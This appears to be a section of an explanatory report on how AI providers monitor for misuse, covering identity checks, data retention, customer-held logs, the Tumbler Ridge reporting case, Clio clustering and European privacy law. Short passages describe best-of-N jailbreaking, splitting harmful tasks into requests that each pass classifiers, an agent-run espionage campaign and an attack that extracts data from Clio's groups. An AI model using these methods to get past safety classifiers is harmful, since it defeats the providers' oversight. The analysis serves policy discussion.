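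No AI provider has published how many forged or borrowed identities get past its checks. Verification companies publish counts of the fakes they catch, which leave out the ones they miss. Researchers have better figures for honest people who fail the checks. In a study published in 2024, the US General Services Administration used 3,991 volunteers to test five commercial services that match a selfie to an identity document. Only two performed equally well across age, sex, race and skin tone, and one of those two still wrongly rejected about 10.5% of people. Another service rejected Black participants more often than other participants.

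A 10.5% error rate matters even if a provider checks only suspicious customers. In the VPN example from the previous section, the detector flagged 1,831 connections, of which 178 came from barred regions and 1,653 were legitimate. If each connection belonged to a different customer and the provider asked them all for documents, about 174 of the legitimate customers would fail. Even if every barred customer also failed or gave up, roughly half of the customers who didn't pass would be legitimate. Allowing several attempts, as Anthropic does, would let some of the legitimate customers pass.

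### Stored documents and people without papers

Persona holds the images of users' IDs and selfies. Anthropic doesn't keep copies, but its staff can open the images through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Persona also collects templates of users' facial geometry, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). Anthropic encrypts the data and limits by contract what its partners may do with it. In the spring it named only Persona and itself as holders of the data, but its current help page refers to "fraud prevention partners", and each additional company is another place where the data could leak.

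Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had such a leak in 2025, when attackers broke into the systems of an outside company that handled its customer support. Discord estimated that they might have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users. Many of those users had sent their IDs to appeal a decision that they were too young, and they can't change their face or date of birth as they could a stolen password.

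Document checks also exclude people without a suitable document. The World Bank has estimated that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Most live in poorer countries and many are children, so few are likely to be paying for a chatbot. Customers with the wrong kind of document may be a larger problem for AI providers. Ukraine gave passports in its government phone app the same legal force as paper ones in 2021, but Anthropic and OpenAI both reject digital IDs. So a refugee who left home with only a phone would fail both companies' checks. Someone whose only passport has expired would also fail them, and may be unable to renew it because visiting their country's consulate isn't safe.

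## The privacy cost of inspecting users and their content

A customer who sends a provider a photo of their passport knows about the check, but providers collect most of their other evidence without the customer noticing, and some of it is much more personal.

### How much each kind of evidence reveals

The table runs roughly from the least revealing evidence to the most revealing.

| Evidence | What it reveals about an ordinary user | What it adds to detection |
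|---|---|---|
| Reply times | Whether there is an intermediary, and a rough distance | Exposes distant VPNs, but not resellers' customers |
| IP address | Country, often the city, and the internet provider | Country, for people who aren't hiding it |
| Clock, language and device traits | The same device at each visit | Catches careless evaders and accounts that share a device |
| Card and phone number | Usually a name | Links accounts with one operator |
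| Hours of activity | Sleep, working days, holidays | Hints at the time zone of a reseller's customers |
| Identity document | Name, face, date of birth, often nationality | Confirms nationality, but little about location or purpose |
| One request | A topic, sometimes an illness or a debt | Catches harmful uses that are clear from the text |
| Months of conversations | Health, beliefs, family, employer, home town | Catches split tasks, distillation and some returning offenders |

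A provider can enforce a regional rule mostly with evidence that reveals less than users' conversations do. If it read those conversations to find out which country people were in, it would also learn about their illnesses and marriages.

To enforce rules about purpose, by contrast, the provider has to look at the requests, often many of them together. Once it stores conversations for that reason, it can also search them for signs of location with almost no extra effort.

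### From an automated scan to disclosure

Inspection usually starts with a classifier that scores a conversation while the model is answering. If the provider keeps nothing afterwards, ordinary users lose little privacy, though a false positive can still block their work.

Storing conversations lets software compare them over days or weeks, but it also exposes them to theft and court orders. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The obligation lasted until late September. It didn't apply to business customers with a zero data retention agreement, because OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or answers.

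Human review exposes a conversation to a stranger, who may read much that has nothing to do with why the conversation was flagged. Disclosure to the police is the most serious step because nobody can undo it.

The main providers' usual terms for business customers differ mostly in how long they store content and who can get an exemption.

| Service | Content kept for abuse checks | Who may read it | Exemption |
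|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after an automated flag | For eligible companies |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Authorised staff and contractors | Zero retention, with OpenAI's approval |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure | Up to 30 days | Authorised employees, after an automated flag | No storage, with Microsoft's approval |
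| Google, paid Gemini API | 55 days | Authorised staff, after an automated flag | On request, for some cloud customers |

People who use the consumer apps have less choice. Google said in its 2025 privacy notice for the Gemini app that it kept human-reviewed conversations for up to three years, detached from the user's account. It also warned people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

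Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to check, because US law requires it to report them.

### The 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it stopped offering zero retention for them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance, 500 of them have a

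1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

chance of at least one success.

This example is a weaker argument for storing text than it looks, because if one account sends the variations, the classifier results that Anthropic keeps anyway would show hundreds of blocked requests. Espionage and data extortion, the other examples, are better arguments, because an attacker can split such work into requests that each score as harmless. One operation in Anthropic's September threat report, summarised in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), targeted about 50 organisations using an AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

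By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It doesn't train models on business customers' data without permission.

Consumers noticed no change from the 30-day retention rule because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but businesses with zero-retention contracts did. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned clients that the rule overrode those contracts and allowed no opt-out. It also noted that the 30 days matched a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, but that order concerns models before release and doesn't give officials access to customers' conversations.

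*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt them. Willing attributes this partly to the GDPR, the European Union's main data-protection law. The GDPR doesn't ban storing data for 30 days, but a firm that adds a new holder of its clients' data may have to notify those clients and rewrite contracts. Some of the data also falls under stricter rules, such as lawyers' duty to control who sees privileged documents.

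### Leaving the logs with the customer

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement, which its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says came out of talks with more than 100 companies. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen log-in details, and sends any alert to the customer. Pogorelec reported the start of a public beta in November, and noted that the alerts contain no prompts or answers and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible companies use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

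OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, two weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. The system sends the customer the full alert and sends OpenAI a signal with the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act.

Such a signal carries very little information by the measure used for device fingerprints. If it had ten categories and four levels of severity, it could take only 40 values, so each signal would carry at most log₂(40), or about 5.3 bits. But a label like "Biological weapons, severe" can still do harm, because it raises a grave suspicion and OpenAI's staff can't open the conversation to see whether it came from a vaccine laboratory. The customer has to appeal and choose to share the evidence.

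Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without keeping some record. In his view, the companies differed mainly over who keeps the evidence, and the hard part is verifying alerts. That work moves to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observed that regulated firms now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

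Anthropic's arrangement suits a bank that wants to know about a thief using its account or an agent exceeding its instructions. It works badly if the customer itself breaks the rules, because a company distilling Claude would receive the warnings about itself. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which companies are eligible, and its real-time classifiers and other enforcement still apply to them.

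### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted eight dead, including five children aged 11 to 13, and 27 wounded. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

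OpenAI's software had flagged the suspected shooter's account. She had described gun violence in her chats, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson that relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees then reviewed the account and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI's policy for contacting police required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

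In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had seen no credible and imminent planning that met this threshold. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed this account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public.

O'Leary said that experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases, and that OpenAI can refer a user to police even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the June account. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria months before the letter, so it could in principle have applied them to accounts it had already banned, but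 O'Leary didn't mention any such review.

The software correctly flagged one dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users. It is harder to judge whether the people who read the conversations made an unreasonable decision, because OpenAI hasn't published how many other accounts looked equally alarming that month but led to no harm. OpenAI also hasn't released the chats. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company turned down a request for them from British Columbia's attorney general. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that it has also gone to court to challenge the provincial privacy commissioner's order for documents.

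The province sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September. It alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that a phone call could have prevented the attack. No court has tested either claim. The second is especially uncertain because police had already visited the family's home over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A call might have changed how police saw those visits, or it might only have led to another visit. In similar suits by victims' families, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims, arguing that the dispute belongs in British Columbia.

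### Should providers have to tell the police?

The commentator Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. The nearest precedent is the 1976 Tarasoff case, in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Supporters of a duty for AI companies can point out that OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations, so most of the loss of privacy had happened before anyone considered calling the police. A ban protects the company's service but not the intended victims, and it didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. A company that decides for itself whether to call the police also has commercial reasons to avoid becoming known for reporting its users.

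The main objection to reporting suspicious users to police is the volume of reports. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 500 of them are planning a serious attack. A detector that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else would flag 450 planners and about 50,000 other people. If reviewers cleared 98% of the innocent people and none of the planners, police would receive 1,450 reports, and 1,000 of them (69%) would be about people who weren't planning an attack. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in a mental-health crisis, for whom a visit from armed officers can be dangerous. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), the law professor Emily Laidlaw called reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

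A company that could be fined for failing to report but not for reporting wrongly would send many more than 1,450 reports. The same duty to report would be dangerous in countries where the police look for dissidents, and it could discourage people from describing violent thoughts when they want help with them. The Logic notes that chatbots hold much more intimate material than the social media posts that Canada's earlier online safety proposals mainly dealt with.

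A duty to report can be limited to what a company already knows. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images they find, but not to search for them. If the law required them to search, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the government and needed a warrant.

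This narrower duty avoids most of the volume problem, and the Tumbler Ridge case is a good argument for it. But a company could escape the duty by employing fewer reviewers or by building systems in which nobody can read the conversations.

Canada hasn't adopted either version. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under the planned online safety law, and the government's bill, introduced in June, does so. The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols (Lethbridge News Now, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, 2026), but it contains no requirement to report violent content to the police (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). In September, British Columbia asked the federal government to change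 the Criminal Code instead.

### Summaries of clustered conversations

A provider can learn how people use its model without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic published a system for this, Clio, in December 2024, in a paper by Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues. It works in four steps:

1. Claude writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
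2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups the similar ones.
3. Claude gives each group a title and description, and the system discards groups with too few users or conversations.
4. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify someone. Analysts see only what is left.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. To test privacy, they had Claude rate the text at each step on a five-point scale for how easily it could identify someone. Private details became rarer with each step and had almost disappeared from the final descriptions. But Claude also wrote those descriptions, so the test could miss details that Claude doesn't classify as identifying.

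The test also assumed that nobody was trying to extract information. An attacker can add invented conversations resembling the target's to a group, so that it reaches the minimum size with only one real person in it. The 2026 paper *Cliopatra* tested this attack on invented medical chats. Given only a target's basic demographics and one symptom, the attack recovered the target's medical history in about 40% of cases.

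Clio has helped Anthropic detect abuse. In September 2024, it revealed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because the overall pattern broke its rules, although no single conversation did. It has also used Clio to look for unauthorised resale of Claude. By comparing Clio's groups with the results of its ordinary classifiers, Anthropic found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who pasted in their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons, and had missed some harmful text when the user asked for a translation.

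To remove accounts, though, some staff must be able to trace a group back to its members, which weakens the privacy protection. The minimum group size also hides the people a provider worries about most. One person asking how to make a poison doesn't form a group, so Clio would not have helped with a user like Van Rootselaar. It is much better suited to finding resellers and spammers, who send thousands of similar requests.

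### Computing on content the provider can't read

Another approach hides conversations from the provider while the model is processing them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) and Google's Private AI Compute (2025) use special hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The user's device first gets a signed report of the server's software and checks it against a published list. It then encrypts the request so that only the isolated program can read it. The program runs the model, encrypts the answer and keeps no data.

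The protection depends on the hardware. In the 2025 attack TEE.fail, researchers placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from the isolated program. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the provider, from whom the system is meant to hide the content, may own the building and so have that access. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, would remove the dependence on hardware, but it is far too slow for large models.

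A misuse classifier can still run inside the isolated program and block a request, but the provider can't find out why it fired. Staff therefore can't clear an innocent biologist, learn a new jailbreak from a real example or give evidence to the police. If the program doesn't store conversations, it also can't detect a task that someone has split over several days. Letting it keep encrypted records, as OpenAI plans to do for some business customers, would solve that problem, but the provider would still depend on alerts it couldn't check.

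### What European law requires

The GDPR allows a company to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds. Consent is a poor ground for catching evaders, who would refuse it. A legal obligation is a valid ground only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so US sanctions don't qualify.

The remaining legal basis is usually "legitimate interests", which requires the provider to have a lawful interest, such as preventing fraud. The processing must be necessary for that interest, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well. The interest must also outweigh the effect on the people concerned.

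Reading conversations hardly seems necessary to establish a user's country if an IP address and a payment card would do. Storing conversations for thirty days is easier to defend, because some attacks can't be found without them. But Anthropic now scans logs in customers' own cloud accounts, so it will have more trouble showing that it needs its own copies, unless the new system misses more attacks. It hasn't published a comparison of the two systems.

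A company needs more than legitimate interests to process data that reveal health, political opinions or ethnic origin, all of which people discuss with chatbots. A classifier that looks for the habits of Russian speakers comes close to inferring ethnic origin, though nationality itself isn't on the list of sensitive data. A separate EU rule, on privacy in electronic communications, generally requires a company to get consent before reading information from someone's device, unless the service strictly needs that information. This rule could cover device fingerprints and checks like the hidden marker in Claude Code.

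Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must let people contest the decision and have a human review it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a ban probably still falls under Article 22 if a human reviewer approves whatever a classifier recommends.

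Losing a chatbot account may not be significant for someone who uses it for recipes, but it is for a developer whose income depends on it. In 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. An email that mentions only "suspicious signals" would hardly meet that standard. If a provider objected that a full explanation would show evaders what to change, a court or data-protection authority would have to weigh the provider's secrets against the customer's right to one.

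### What people stop asking

Inspection also affects people it never flags if they avoid subjects because someone might be watching. The legal scholar Jon Penney (2016) compared views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

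Reading an encyclopedia article on terrorism is legal, so most of the lost views would probably have come from curious or worried people. But both studies concern government surveillance and a sudden scandal, so a company's retention policy may have a weaker effect.

People seem to mind human readers more than software. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, 239 people discussed their health and feelings with the same kind of animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person did. If that carries over to chatbots, human review, or even the possibility of it, discourages more questions than automated scanning does.

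Companies also hold back, as Microsoft and the regulated firms did with Fable 5. People who break the rules adapt too, like the user in mainland China who at first wrote to Claude only in English. A provider that measures misuse from conversations may therefore see less misuse when the people responsible have only become more careful.

No provider has published how many ordinary questions its monitoring deters, and a provider's logs don't include the questions users decided not to ask. A provider could instead run an experiment, showing a prominent notice about human review to a random half of new users and using a system like Clio to compare the topics the two groups raise. If the group that saw the notice asked fewer questions about depression or debt, that would be a harm of the review. The provider would also have to count the people who read the notice and never came back.
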